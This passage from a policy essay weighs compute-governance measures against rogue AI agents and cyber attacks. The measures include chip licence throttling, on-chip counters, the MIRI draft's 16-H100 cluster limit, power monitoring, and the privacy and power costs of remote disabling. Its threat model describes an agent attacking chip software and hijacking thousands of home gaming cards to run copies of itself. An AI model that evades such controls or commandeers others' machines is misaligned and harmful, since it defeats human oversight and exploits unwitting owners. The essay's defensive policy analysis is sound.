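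RAND describes a simpler design that would slow a chip to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. A hundred copies of an AI system running on one server would then produce only as much text together as one copy normally does. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but software can access the counters because Nvidia designed them for finding faults. They would therefore offer little protection against an agent that is good at breaking software.

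Nobody has built a working version of the secure designs. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is possible but expect early ones to be less secure. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the feature. If work began now, enough chips would have it between 2032 and 2034. If training efficiency tripled every year until then, training a model to a given ability would take less than a four-hundredth of the compute it takes today.

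Ansari argues that chips don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as they make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and leave evidence when a government cheats. An AI agent would be an unusual opponent because it could attack the chip's software with great skill but would need human help to open the enclosure.

### Small clusters and home computers

The MIRI draft has the best-known proposal for limiting small clusters. It would allow clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents of processing power, or more than 1,280 GB of chip memory, only in monitored facilities. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, exchanged more than 25 gigabits per second, or worked on a job together.

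Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s, which hardly any private individual would reach but which would make illegal training too slow. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s take 18 days to perform 10²² operations, six months to perform 10²³ and five years to perform 10²⁴. The same limit leaves ample compute for running models, as the table shows.

| Threshold | Equivalent in H100s | Copies of Kimi K2.6 that fit just below it | Status |
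|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, cluster reporting | 101,000 | 250,000 to 1.3 million | Revoked |
| US remote-access rule, per customer | 758 | 1,900 to 9,500 | In force |
| MIRI draft, unmonitored clusters | 16 | 40 to 200 | Proposal |

Chips with more memory raise the last figure. A server with eight H200s counts as eight H100-equivalents and has 1,128 GB of memory, so it would stay under both of the draft's limits. By the earlier formula, it could run about 600 copies with short contexts. The memory limit would have to fall below 500 GB to stop an unmonitored server from running Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits.

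The limit would also have to shrink over time. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a single H100 will be able to do the work of 16 of today's in two and a half years' time. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued. They doubt that governments could monitor these machines and consider it morally undesirable to try, which is another reason they want to restrict research.

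Limits on compute are harder to enforce when the hardware is smaller. Training BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, which an electricity company could notice. Two H100 servers at full power use 480 kilowatt-hours a day, about as much as 16 American homes, and a single gaming card uses 14. No published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise false alarms, even for large sites.

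A rule about ownership would also miss hijacked home computers. If an agent runs separate small models on a thousand gaming cards, each card's owner has obeyed the law and probably doesn't know about the agent. To prevent this through compute limits, a government would have to ban or monitor graphics cards that millions of people use for games, design and study. Securing those computers against intruders would address the problem more directly and benefit their owners.

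### What limits cost everyone else

Monitoring chips raises privacy problems even in data centres. To know what a chip is doing, a regulator or cloud provider needs information about a customer's work, which may include medical records or trade secrets. Designs like the one by Petrie and colleagues would reveal less, but Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible.

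Remote disabling would also give great power to whoever controls it. At present that would mostly be the United States, because its companies design the leading chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring the consent of several governments. This would make abuse harder but would also slow the response to an agent that spreads within hours. A stolen master key would also be disastrous, because an attacker could use it to switch off the defenders' chips.

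Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could help authoritarian governments, because it centralises AI hardware and tracks researchers, but argue that uncontrolled development would concentrate power even more by giving a handful of people control of a superintelligent system. This argument is persuasive only to someone who thinks such a system is likely soon. It is a much weaker justification for a strict limit meant to prevent ordinary cyber attacks.

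Other critics doubt that controls can last. Ansari quotes Mueller's view that AI compute is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would therefore require controlling computers in general. Ansari also cites a model in which very strict export controls encourage the rival country to develop its own chips sooner. Both objections are stronger against permanent limits than against measures meant to gain a few years.

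Limits on compute would also restrict defenders. The model Hugging Face used in its investigation could fit on an eight-chip server. The MIRI draft would allow that server, but a limit low enough to stop attackers from running similar models would ban it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's 100-flaw example, a limit that cut both sides' effort from 100 units to 10 would leave the attacker with nine flaws the defender had not found, instead of none. If only the defender obeyed the limit, the attacker would have 90.

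Responders with only conventional tools lose less from limits on compute because they have no AI hardware to give up. Any limit that reduces the number of attacking copies helps them if attackers can't easily get around it. Customer checks and fast account suspension at cloud companies come closest to this today. They apply to the machines that can run the most capable models, and they still let a hospital buy its own server.
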